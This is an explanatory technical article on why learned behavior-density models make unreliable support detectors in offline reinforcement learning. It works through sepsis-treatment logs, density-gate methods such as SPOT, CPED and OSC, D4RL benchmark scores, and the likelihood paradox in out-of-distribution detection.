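# Why learned behavior-density models fail as support detectors in offline reinforcement learning

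## What a support check does in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. Usually the agent learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot act until training is over. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as a field where this may be the only workable approach, since a hospital could not let a partly trained program experiment on patients.

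A fixed log covers only some of the actions open to the agent. A support check tests whether the process that generated the log could have taken a given action in a given situation. If the process could not have taken the action, the log holds no evidence about what the action would do, and the agent should avoid it. A common check fits a probability model to the logged actions and treats high density as a sign of support.

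### A log from intensive care

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, worked with a typical log. It comes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records, and covers 18,377 intensive care stays of adults with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection; 5.9% of the stays ended in death. The two researchers cut each stay into time steps, for which the convention in this field is four hours. Each step supplies four things:

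- a state s, which is a summary of the patient's history so far, computed by a neural network from 38 measurements and background facts per step;
- an action a, one of 25 treatments (five levels of intravenous fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure);
- a reward r, which is 100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives and 0 otherwise;
- the next state s′.

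The behavior policy, written π_β(a|s), is the process that chose the actions in the log, which here is the combined habit of many clinicians. The log records only the treatment each patient received, not how likely the other 24 were, so Sun and Tang had to estimate π_β. For each state, they found the most similar states in the data and used the treatments given there to predict the clinicians' choice.

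Coverage in such logs is uneven. In another sepsis log from the same database, *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) reports that the most common treatment, the lowest range of both fluid and vasopressor, made up 27.1% of the steps and the least common 1.9%. Those shares are for all patients combined, and for a particular patient, several of the 25 treatments may have no close precedent. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) shows clinicians this gap by sorting treatments into accepted, rejected and unobserved ranges.

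### How maximizing the Q-function finds the errors

Most offline methods learn a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. With a reward of 100 for survival, Q is roughly the patient's percentage chance of surviving. Training goes through the logged steps and moves Q(s,a) toward a target:

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1 (0.99 in Sun and Tang's training), makes later rewards count slightly less. This update, called a backup, carries value from the next state back to the current one. The maximum is a problem because it is taken over every action, including those that no clinician took in s′.

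Suppose that the best treatment in s′ has a true value of 70. Clinicians used two treatments there, and the Q-function has learned values of 70 and 66 for them. Nobody used a third treatment, so no logged outcome constrains its value, and the network's estimate depends on how its weights happen to extrapolate. If the estimate is 40, the maximum is still 70. If it is 95, the maximum selects it and overestimates the value of s′ by 25. The maximum can therefore be too high on average even when the errors at unlogged actions are not biased upward. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named these errors extrapolation error and pointed out that maximization turns noise into persistent overestimation.

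The backup then spreads the mistake. The previous state receives a target of 0.99 × 95 = 94.05 when the right figure is 69.3. That earlier state and its logged treatment may have plenty of data behind them, and their value is now wrong by almost 25 points anyway. If the same path leads through ten earlier steps, about 22.6 points of error reach the first of them. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, state the general rule as an inequality. Let ζ_k(s,a) be the total error of the Q-function after k rounds of backups and δ_k(s,a) the new error that round k adds. Then

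ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max_a′ E_s′[ζ_{k−1}(s′,a′)]

where E_s′ is the average over next states. Old error shrinks only by the factor γ and new error comes on top. At actions outside the log δ_k is likely to be large, because training never reduces the error there directly.

An online agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action, seeing a poor result and lowering the estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the overestimate stays.

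Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect on a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one agent controlled the robot and so produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, the data came from an expert controller, but the agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data for a simulated running robot and got negative returns alongside very large positive Q-values. Adding samples did not close the gap.

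The problem depends on which actions the log leaves out, so it does not arise with every log. Levine and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning can do reasonably well on some logs, and that a log of uniformly random actions should cause little trouble, since every action then has the same probability and none falls outside the data.

### Support

Under the simplest definition, an action has support in a state if the behavior policy gives it a probability above zero (π_β(a|s) > 0). This works for 25 discrete treatments but fails for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint. Any exact value of a continuous action has probability zero, so the definition has to use probability density instead, and the usual densities are positive everywhere. A bell curve with standard deviation 1 still has a density of about 8 × 10⁻²³ ten standard deviations from its center, so an action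 there would count as supported even though no log of realistic size would contain it.

The working definition therefore sets a threshold ε and counts an action as supported when

π_β(a|s) > ε

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats very unlikely actions like those with zero probability because the log contains few or no examples of either, so the Q-function has little to learn from. Choosing the threshold ε also involves a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on performance loss with one term that grows as the allowed policies move away from the data and another that grows as the rule excludes good policies. Lowering ε raises the first term and reduces the second.

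Having support is a looser demand than resembling the behavior policy. The usual measure of resemblance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = E_{x∼P}[log P(x)/Q(x)]

which is the average, over draws from P, of the log ratio of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. (Q here stands for a distribution and has nothing to do with the Q-function.)

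Suppose clinicians had chosen among the 25 treatments uniformly at random, and a learned policy π always gives the single best one. Then KL(π‖π_β) = log 25, or about 3.2 nats, while KL(π_β‖π) is infinite, because π gives probability zero to treatments that the clinicians used. Yet π stays within the support. Levine and colleagues use random behavior to argue against KL limits, because a tight limit would force the policy to stay random even when the data would allow it to be very good. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) also describe the support constraint as the least restrictive of the common ones. They add that it requires an accurate model of the behavior policy, which is hard to get when actions have many dimensions and clinicians or operators solve the same problem in several different ways.

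### The density gate and its three uses

Since nobody has π_β itself, practitioners fit a behavior-density model π̂_β(a|s) to the log, for example a mixture of bell curves or a neural generative model. The density gate is the rule that accepts action a in state s when

log π̂_β(a|s) > log ε

The model that checks support has to be separate from the policy it checks. If a policy certified its own actions, any action it proposed would count as supported. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that picks among many candidate actions, fits a second model to the log for this reason.

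One use of the gate is as a penalty while the policy trains. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the strict requirement that the policy's action clear the threshold in every state. That gives too many constraints to solve, possibly infinitely many, so they require it only on average over the logged states and then fold the average into the training objective:

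maximize E_s[Q(s,π(s)) + λ log π̂_β(π(s)|s)]

Here π(s) is the action the policy takes and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Enforcing the constraint on average instead of in every state makes the problem solvable but weakens the support check, because a large enough overestimate in Q can outweigh a low density in any one state.

The gate can also filter the actions that enter a backup. The target becomes r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum taken only over actions whose density exceeds ε. In the example above, this removes the treatment with the false value of 95, and the target returns to 69.3. Sun and Tang train this way, masking out any treatment whose estimated probability in the next state falls below ε, and they tried eight values of ε. Even when π_β is known exactly, the filter can leave the final Q-function below the optimal one. Wu and colleagues show that the gap can be as large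 as α(ε)/(1−γ), where α(ε) is the most that the restriction can change the value in a single backup. With γ = 0.99, this worst-case gap is a hundred times α(ε).

After training, the gate can serve as a runtime trigger. If it rejects an action the agent proposes, the system stops, asks a person or switches to a simpler controller. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes an early related method, in which the learned policy copies the baseline policy's probability for any action that the log rarely contains in that state. This method uses counts, so it needs no density model. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues built a trigger for robots that fold towels and clean up spills. Their best score comes from a density model of the robot's observations, whereas a density gate would score its actions. The system raises a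 flag when the score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful runs. Such alarms can help a system to defer or halt, but *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that they cannot guarantee safety.

The uses differ in the states where the gate has to work. Levine and colleagues point out that standard offline training evaluates the policy and the Q-function only at states from the log, so a penalty or a backup filter queries the density model only at those states. Methods that also train on simulated states are an exception. A runtime trigger has to work at every state the agent reaches, and an agent that acts differently from the clinicians will reach states that they did not.

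### False accepts and false rejections

A false rejection is a supported action that the gate turns down. The agent then has to take another supported action, or a person has to answer a needless call. Intensive treatments are rare in the sepsis logs, so a strict gate could steer the agent away from them even for patients who need them. The loss is still of a familiar kind, because the agent chooses among treatments whose results are in the log.

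A false accept is an unsupported action that the gate scores as familiar, and it lets extrapolation error back in. A gate that correctly rejects 999 of 1,000 unsupported actions still fails if the remaining one has the highest Q-value, because the maximum selects that action and the backup spreads its value to earlier states. Calibration often controls the less dangerous mistake, rejecting a supported action. For example, the statistical guarantee that Xu and colleagues attach to their threshold limits false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures.

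Density gates produce false accepts in two main ways. First, at a state far from every state in the log, the density model extrapolates and can return a high density for actions that nobody took in any comparable situation. Second, policy optimization looks for the action with the highest Q-value among those that pass the gate, so it tends to find actions that the gate wrongly accepts. This second failure is a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking its target once something is optimized against it.

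## Fitting a behavior-density model and setting its threshold

Building a density gate requires fitting a model to the logged actions, computing a log density from it, choosing a threshold and connecting the result to the learner. Each step affects which unsupported actions the gate lets through.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Most methods fit the model by maximum likelihood. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the fit as

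π̂_β = argmax_π̂ E_(s,a)∼D[log π̂(a|s)]

where D is the log. Training raises the average log density that the model gives to the logged actions. The same paper defines the behavior policy as the distribution of actions found in the log for each state, so the fit has a single target even when dozens of clinicians produced the data.

Raising this average is equivalent to lowering KL(π_β‖π̂_β) averaged over the logged states, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the model. Unlogged actions do not enter the average. Their density falls only because the density in each state must integrate to 1, so any mass the model adds at logged actions must come from elsewhere, and the objective does not control where.

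Logs with continuous states are harder to fit because they typically contain only one action per state (*Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*, 2024). The model can learn a range of actions for a state only by pooling data from states that its network represents similarly.

### What density each model family returns

The simplest family is the Gaussian. A network takes the state and outputs a mean μ_d and a standard deviation σ_d for each action dimension d. Wang and colleagues spell out the log density, which is a closed formula:

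log π̂_β(a|s) = −½ Σ_d [(a_d − μ_d)²/σ_d² + log 2π + 2 log σ_d]

It takes one pass through the network and is exact. Moving one standard deviation from the mean costs half a nat per dimension.

A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate groups of actions. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by steering 1 unit left or right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian has its mean at 0, which steers straight into the obstacle, and a standard deviation of about 1. Its log density is −0.92 at 0 and −1.42 at the two actions drivers took, while the true log density at 0 is about −48.6. Any threshold that accepts the typical logged actions therefore also accepts the collision. A mixture of several Gaussians fixes this example and still has a closed formula for its density, but it requires choosing the number of components.

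A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) can represent more shapes because it adds a hidden variable z, usually with a standard normal distribution p(z). A decoder network turns the state and z into a distribution over actions. The model's density at an action is the average over every z:

p_ψ(a|s) = ∫ p_ψ(a|z,s) p(z) dz

This integral has no practical exact solution when the decoder is a neural network. A second network, the encoder q(z|a,s), therefore proposes values of z that could have produced the action, and the model is trained on the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

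ELBO(s,a) = E_z∼q[log p_ψ(a|z,s)] − KL(q(z|a,s)‖p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the action, and the second penalizes the encoder for diverging from the prior p(z). The ELBO is lower than log p_ψ(a|s) by exactly KL(q(z|a,s)‖p_ψ(z|a,s)), which measures how far the encoder's distribution over z is from the model's true posterior.

An importance-weighted version narrows the gap. It draws L values of z from the encoder, computes the weight w = p_ψ(a,z|s)/q(z|a,s) for each, and takes the log of the average weight. Suppose w is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so that the model's density is 0.5 and its log is −0.69. With L = 1 the estimate averages −1.20, which is the ELBO. With L = 2 it averages −0.95, and it approaches −0.69 as L grows. Each extra draw requires another pass through the decoder. The bound holds only on average. In this example, half of the single-draw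 estimates are log 0.9, or −0.11, which is above the model's log density. Outside control problems, *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) uses the ELBO to estimate support when fine-tuning a language model that handles online reviews.

A normalizing flow avoids the bound. It learns an invertible function f that turns an action into a point of standard normal noise, and the density follows from the change-of-variables rule:

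log π̂_β(a|s) = log p_0(f(a;s)) + log |det ∂f(a;s)/∂a|

Here p_0 is the noise density, and the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around a. With f(a;s) = (a − μ)/σ, the formula reduces to the Gaussian. Designers restrict the layers of f so that the determinant is easy to compute. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, attribute the limited use of flows in reinforcement learning partly to a belief that they are not expressive enough, and they argue against that belief. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) also reports that recent autoregressive flows generate much better samples and keep exact likelihoods. In each case, "exact" refers to the model's density, which can still differ from the true density.

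Some flows move noise to an action along a learned velocity field instead of through a fixed stack of layers. Computing their log density requires integrating the field's divergence along the whole path. *Truncated Rectified Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with One-Step Sampling* (2026) considers this too slow for online training, even if the divergence is estimated instead of computed exactly. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) still use the integral in the offline setting in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They approximate the path with ten steps and store the density of every logged state-action pair in advance, but each new action that the policy proposes still needs its own integral.

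Diffusion models add noise to logged actions and train a network to predict the noise. Methods that only sample candidate actions from a fitted model need no density, and Mao and colleagues put them in a separate group. A density gate does need one, and a diffusion model does not supply it directly, so the common substitute is the network's average error in predicting the noise, which is higher for unfamiliar actions. This error approximates −log π_β(a|s) only after dropping constants and weights, so it is not in nats and needs a threshold set on its own scale. The average also runs over noise levels and noise draws, so an accurate score takes many network passes. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) pairs a diffusion model of the actions with another of the states.

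A kernel estimate needs no training. It places a small bump on each logged action A_i and adds the bumps, so the density at a is proportional to Σ_i K((A_i − a)/h), where K is the bump and h its width. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) suggests this for the distribution of actions over the whole log. A gate also needs to condition on the state, so it would have to weight each logged action by how close its state is to the queried one. Each query takes more compute as the log grows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that traditional estimators often fail in this setting because the data have too many dimensions.

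### Choosing the threshold

Log densities have no natural cutoff, since their values depend on the units and the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues describe a quantile of the behavior density as the common choice. To set it on validation data, a practitioner would:

1. keep some of the log out of training, say 10,000 state-action pairs, choosing whole patient stays because neighboring steps of one stay resemble each other;
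2. compute the fitted model's log density for each held-out pair;
3. sort the values and take the 100th lowest as log ε, if the gate may reject 1% of logged actions.

The threshold has to be set on held-out pairs because a flexible model gives higher densities to its training pairs than to new ones. A threshold set on training pairs would be too high and would reject more than 1% of new logged actions.

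The 1% is a false-rejection rate, and it holds only for states and actions like those in the log. The validation set contains no unsupported actions, so it can't be used to measure how often the detector accepts them. In the driving example, the Gaussian would pass this calibration and still accept the action that causes the collision.

A single threshold for all states can also reject typical actions in some states while accepting unusual ones in others. Suppose a robot has six joints, and the logged controller's standard deviation at every joint was 0.1 in one state and 1 in another. The most typical action has a log density of 8.3 in the first state and −5.5 in the second. A threshold of −3 therefore rejects every action in the second state, but in the first it accepts an action that puts one joint's command about 4.75 standard deviations from its usual value.

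Several methods use a local scale for this reason. *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* uses the standard deviation of a fitted Gaussian in each state as the width of the familiar region. Wang and colleagues standardize log densities among the candidate actions in a state. This ranks the candidates but does not show whether any of them has support.

Chae and colleagues compare a global threshold, the lowest density that the model gives to any state-action pair in the log, with a local one. The global threshold rejects no logged action, but a single odd record can lower it. The local threshold is the density of the action logged for the current state, so it is higher where that action was more common. They recommend the global threshold for logs with many states and little variety of action, and the local one for logs with few states and varied actions.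 The choice clearly affected the score on two of the three datasets they tested.

### Supported Policy Optimization in full

Supported Policy Optimization (SPOT) is the method of Wu and colleagues that uses the gate as a penalty. Since a separate constraint for every state would be too many to solve, it requires only that the policy clear the threshold on average over the logged states:

E_s[log π_β(π(s)|s)] > log ε

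The average lets one state violate the constraint if others compensate. Suppose log ε is −5 and the policy picks actions with a log density of −1 in nine states and −40 in a tenth. The average is −4.9, so the policy satisfies the constraint, although the density of its action in the tenth state is e³⁵ times too low. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) averages over states for the same reason and so has the same problem.

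SPOT turns this constraint into a penalty, giving the loss −Q(s,π(s)) − λ log π̂_β(π(s)|s), averaged over the same states. The weight λ replaces the threshold ε and sets how strict the check is. In practice SPOT also divides Q by its average absolute value in each training batch, so a typical Q term is about 1. With λ = 0.05, overestimating an action's Q by that typical amount lowers the loss by 1, which is enough to offset a drop of 20 nats in log density, or a density almost 500 million times lower. With λ = 0.5, the same overestimate offsets a drop of only 2 nats.

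SPOT first fits a conditional VAE to the logged pairs for 100,000 steps, freezes it, and then runs a million steps of TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside two Q-functions and uses the lower of their estimates. The only change to TD3 is the loss above, which moves the policy's action toward both higher Q and higher estimated density. SPOT estimates log π̂_β with the single-sample ELBO (L = 1). Wu and colleagues got similar scores on the locomotion tasks with L = 5 and L = 10.

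They describe the ELBO as an approximate lower bound on log π_β. It is only approximate because the ELBO bounds log p_ψ, the log density of the fitted model, and p_ψ can be higher or lower than π_β. Suppose that a VAE trained on the drivers blurs the gap between left and right, and gives steering straight ahead a log density of −2.0 and an ELBO of −2.4. A gate with log ε = −3 accepts the action, although its true log density is −48.6. Raising L would move the estimate toward −2.0, further from the true value, which may be one reason why a tighter bound brought no gain.

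Wu and colleagues chose λ by testing trained policies in the simulator. They tried up to six values per dataset with three random seeds each, then reran the best value with ten new seeds. On one walking-robot dataset, training failed at λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 because the penalty was too weak. Someone with only logged data could not have discovered this before deploying the policy, and Wu and colleagues list the reliance on online evaluation as a limitation. Han and colleagues adjust λ automatically during training, raising it when the average log density of the policy's actions is below the threshold and lowering it when the average is above. In their runs, λ typically rose early, while the Q-function was still poor, and then decayed.

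### Two replacements for the autoencoder

Zhang and colleagues replace the VAE because, in their view, it models distributions with several peaks poorly and because SPOT has only a lower bound on the density, while a gate needs the density itself. Their method, CPED, uses a flow-GAN, which is a normalizing flow trained partly by maximum likelihood and partly against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated actions from logged ones. They argue that both kinds of training are needed. Maximum likelihood alone tends to spread density over every peak, including improbable ones, and works poorly when the model cannot match the true distribution. Adversarial training alone can yield poor likelihoods and miss some peaks.

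They also prove that, under smoothness conditions, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. That divergence is an average over the behavior policy's own actions, so it can be small while the model is badly wrong on actions the behavior policy never takes.

CPED sets an explicit threshold at the mean likelihood of the training batch, which is strict. If the mean is over log densities and the model is a Gaussian, the threshold lies half a nat per dimension below the peak, and about 32% of logged actions fall below it in one dimension and 42% in six. CPED enforces the threshold through a penalty, so it does not block these actions outright. Zhang and colleagues reject quantiles as hard to set in many dimensions, and their threshold scored higher on most locomotion tasks than what they call the traditional quantile setting. But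 that setting fixed ε at 0, so the comparison is weak evidence against a quantile chosen on validation data.

The 2025 paper *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* criticizes SPOT's penalty first, then its VAE. Because the penalty is proportional to log density, it pulls the policy toward common actions even inside the support. If two supported actions have log densities of −1 and −4 and λ = 0.5, SPOT prefers the common one unless the rare one is better by more than 1.5 on the normalized Q scale. In a small grid task where the behavior policy chose the right move less and less often as it neared the goal, SPOT failed in the later steps.

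The paper's method, Only Support Constraint (OSC), gives every action above the threshold the same bonus λ and every action below it nothing. This step function cannot guide training by gradients, so OSC uses a steep sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead. SPOT's penalty changes gradually near the threshold, so a small density error has a small effect, but in OSC the same error can switch the whole bonus on or off. OSC therefore replaces the VAE, which according to the paper is likely to make considerable errors, with the noise-prediction error of a diffusion model.

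OSC still needs a well-chosen threshold. On a walking-robot dataset, it performed best at a moderate value, which is consistent with the trade-off in ε. Because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from the threshold, it also provides almost no gradient to move actions far outside the support back toward it.

### Penalizing the Q-function

A density model can also act on the Q-function instead of the policy. Chae and colleagues give each action the weight

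w(s,a) = max(0, 1 − π̂_β(a|s)/ε)

and add a term to the Q-function's loss that lowers Q(s,a) in proportion to w. The weight is zero at or above the threshold and grows to 1 as the density falls to zero. For a small problem with a table of values in place of a network, they prove that this leaves the Q-values of accepted actions unbiased and pushes the others down. The result excludes one case, in which π_β(a|s) is zero and w is zero as well. That case is a false accept. They call it highly unlikely, given a strong density model, but the proof does not rule it out.

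### Benchmark scores

The results for all these methods are on D4RL, a public collection of simulated control tasks with fixed logs. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The locomotion total covers nine datasets of running, hopping and walking robots. The AntMaze total covers six datasets in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The totals for Chae and colleagues are sums of their single-dataset scores.

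| Method | Source | Density model | Locomotion (of about 900) | AntMaze (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, 2022 | Wu and colleagues | VAE, single-sample ELBO | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| CPED, 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | Flow-GAN | 791.7 | 376.8 |
| OSC, 2025 | *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Diffusion | 818.2 | 374.3 |
| ACPO, 2026 | Han and colleagues | Gaussian | 802.7 | 432.0 |
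| Flow Actor-Critic, 2026 | Chae and colleagues | Continuous flow | 794.1 | 543.0 |

In 2022, SPOT's locomotion total was well ahead of its rivals' totals, the best of which was Conservative Q-Learning's 698.5. On AntMaze, SPOT trailed Implicit Q-Learning, which scored 392.4 and needs no density model.

The later totals do not rise with the quality of the density model. A plain Gaussian beats the flow-GAN on both sets of tasks, and a rough diffusion score gives the best locomotion total. But each method also changed the policy, the loss or the tuning, so differences in the totals cannot be attributed to the density model alone.

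Flow Actor-Critic allows a cleaner comparison, because without its density penalty it reduces to an earlier method, flow Q-learning. The scores that Chae and colleagues list for flow Q-learning add up to 646.6 on locomotion and 501.0 on AntMaze. Flow Actor-Critic's totals are about 148 points higher on locomotion and 42 points higher on AntMaze, where flow Q-learning already had most of the lead over SPOT.

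## Why a good likelihood on held-out logs does not certify the gate

Practitioners usually judge a behavior-density model by its held-out likelihood, the average log density it gives to logged actions kept out of training. A high value is evidence that the model fits the actions the behavior policy took. But held-out likelihood, like threshold calibration, does not test the model on unsupported actions.

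### A model with a false bump

Consider a single state and one continuous action. The behavior policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, written N(0, 0.1²). The fitted model is right about this except that it moves 1% of its probability to a false bump around 0.8, where nobody ever acted:

π̂_β(a) = 0.99 · N(a; 0, 0.1²) + 0.01 · N(a; 0.8, 0.05²)

The bump adds almost nothing at the logged actions, so the model's density there is 0.99 times the true density. This lowers the held-out log-likelihood by 0.01 nats, from 0.884 to 0.874.

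If the gate's threshold is set to admit logged actions out to three standard deviations, which is 99.7% of them, then log ε is the model's log density at a = 0.3, or −3.13. The model's log density at a = 0.8 is −2.53, so the gate accepts that action, along with every other action from about 0.745 to 0.855. The true log density at a = 0.8 is about −30.6, so the model overstates the density there by a factor of more than a trillion.

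A practitioner would not notice the loss of 0.01 nats, because they don't know the true value of 0.884 and the average over 10,000 held-out actions has a standard error of 0.007. Choosing the model with the better held-out score can even mean choosing the one with the bump, since a plain Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.112 instead of 0.1 loses 0.012 nats. That Gaussian would have rejected a = 0.8, where its log density is −24.2. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) raises this objection to model selection in general, since the validation samples all come from the data distribution.

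Held-out likelihood limits how much probability the model can place outside the true support, but not how high the density can be there. If the model is κ nats worse than the true distribution, at most 1 − e^(−κ) of its probability lies outside the true support, which is about 1% for κ = 0.01. A gate thresholds density, and even a small amount of probability can exceed any density threshold if it is concentrated in a narrow enough region. If the false bump had a width of 0.001 instead of 0.05, a weight of 0.012% would be enough to pass the gate.

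This gets worse with more action dimensions. Suppose the false bump still holds 1% of the probability and is half as wide as the true distribution in every direction. With one action dimension, its peak is 2% as dense as the peak of the logged actions. With six, it is 65% as dense, and with seven, it is denser than any logged action.

Held-out likelihood is an average over states. A model that loses 1 nat in one state out of a hundred and nothing elsewhere has an average loss of 0.01 nats, but in that one state it could be putting 63% of its probability on unsupported actions.

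### Image models that prefer foreign data

The best-known evidence that this happens with real models comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one set of images and computed the likelihood it assigned to another. They paired CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) with SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) with MNIST (handwritten digits). The scores are in bits per dimension, where lower means a higher likelihood.

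| Training set | Score on training images | Score on held-out images | Score on foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Glow assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so the gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension is roughly 2,290 nats per image. The held-out score did not reveal this problem, because it was close to the training score and not far from the full-size Glow's 3.35 bits per dimension.

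Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in VAEs and in PixelCNNs, which generate an image one pixel at a time, and stopping training early did not prevent it. The literature calls this pattern the likelihood paradox. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. AUROC is the probability that a random image from the model's own distribution scores higher than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image, so guessing would give 50%. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposed a remedy for continuous flows.

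The paradox does not occur when the model is trained on house numbers and tested on the photographs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, report that likelihood is then a nearly perfect detector. A successful test against one foreign dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model will detect another. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found no correlation between a model's likelihood and its ability to detect foreign images, and a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with modern generative models.

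### Entropy, volume and misfit

Researchers disagree about the cause, and Li and colleagues still called it unresolved in 2024. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point to entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If P_θ is the fitted model, with density p_θ, and Q is the distribution of the foreign data, then

E_Q[log p_θ] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

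where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Foreign data lose likelihood by differing from the model and gain it by being concentrated. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example that needs no neural network. Let the data follow N(0, 1) and let the model be exactly right. Its average log density on its own data is −1.42. On foreign data from N(0, 0.1²) the KL term costs 1.81 nats, but the entropy is −0.88, so the average is −0.92 and the foreign data win.

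Kim and Yoon's experiment supports the entropy account. They added random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy, and the AUROC rose toward 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) begin *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* with a related puzzle about why the models that give house numbers such high density never generate any. This is possible because a region's probability is roughly its density times its volume, so a dense region can have almost no probability if its volume is tiny. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε′ in the third. The foreign cloud has a small share δ of the probability, with width σ in one direction and ε′ in the other two. Its peak density exceeds the main cloud's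 whenever ε′ is below about σδ. With σ = 1, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, it is about ten times as high. The false bump has the same structure in one dimension.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) notes that in high dimensions, a single Gaussian almost never generates points near its peak, although their density is high. It proposes accepting only inputs whose density is typical of the model's own samples, so an input can be rejected for having too high a density as well as too low a one.

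Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the fitted model wrongly puts density on the foreign images, not that those images lie where the true density is high. Sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so the true density there should be zero, and a perfect model would separate the two sets without error. They add that a model with good samples and a good held-out likelihood can still fail in this way. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of the argument. If the supports don't overlap and the model is perfect, KL(Q‖P_θ) is infinite and the foreign data should score −∞. The actual scores are finite, so misfit is probably part of the cause.

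### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfectly fitted model would have another problem, because the exact density can rank the same points differently when the data are written in other coordinates (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). Under the change-of-variables rule that normalizing flows use, density falls where a change of coordinates stretches the space and rises where it squeezes it.

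Suppose clinicians' doses of a drug have a density of 0.05 per milligram at 1 mg and 0.01 per milligram at 20 mg. A gate with a threshold of 0.03 accepts the small dose and rejects the large one. If the same doses are recorded as natural logarithms, the density at each point is multiplied by the dose, which gives 0.05 at 1 mg and 0.2 at 20 mg. A threshold between these values accepts the large dose and rejects the small one, although the clinicians' behavior has not changed.

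The same issue arises with robot controllers that squash an unbounded command u into the allowed range with a = tanh(u). At a = 0.99 the log density of a is 3.9 nats higher than that of u, while at a = 0 the two are equal. Nothing about the robot determines which of the two densities the threshold should apply to.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give points almost any densities. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, then for any continuous positive score bounded away from zero, some continuous invertible change of coordinates makes the density at each point equal the score. One such change makes the density uniform, so a density gate must accept every point or none. In two or more dimensions, another change swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a standard Gaussian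 therefore does not determine which points are normal.

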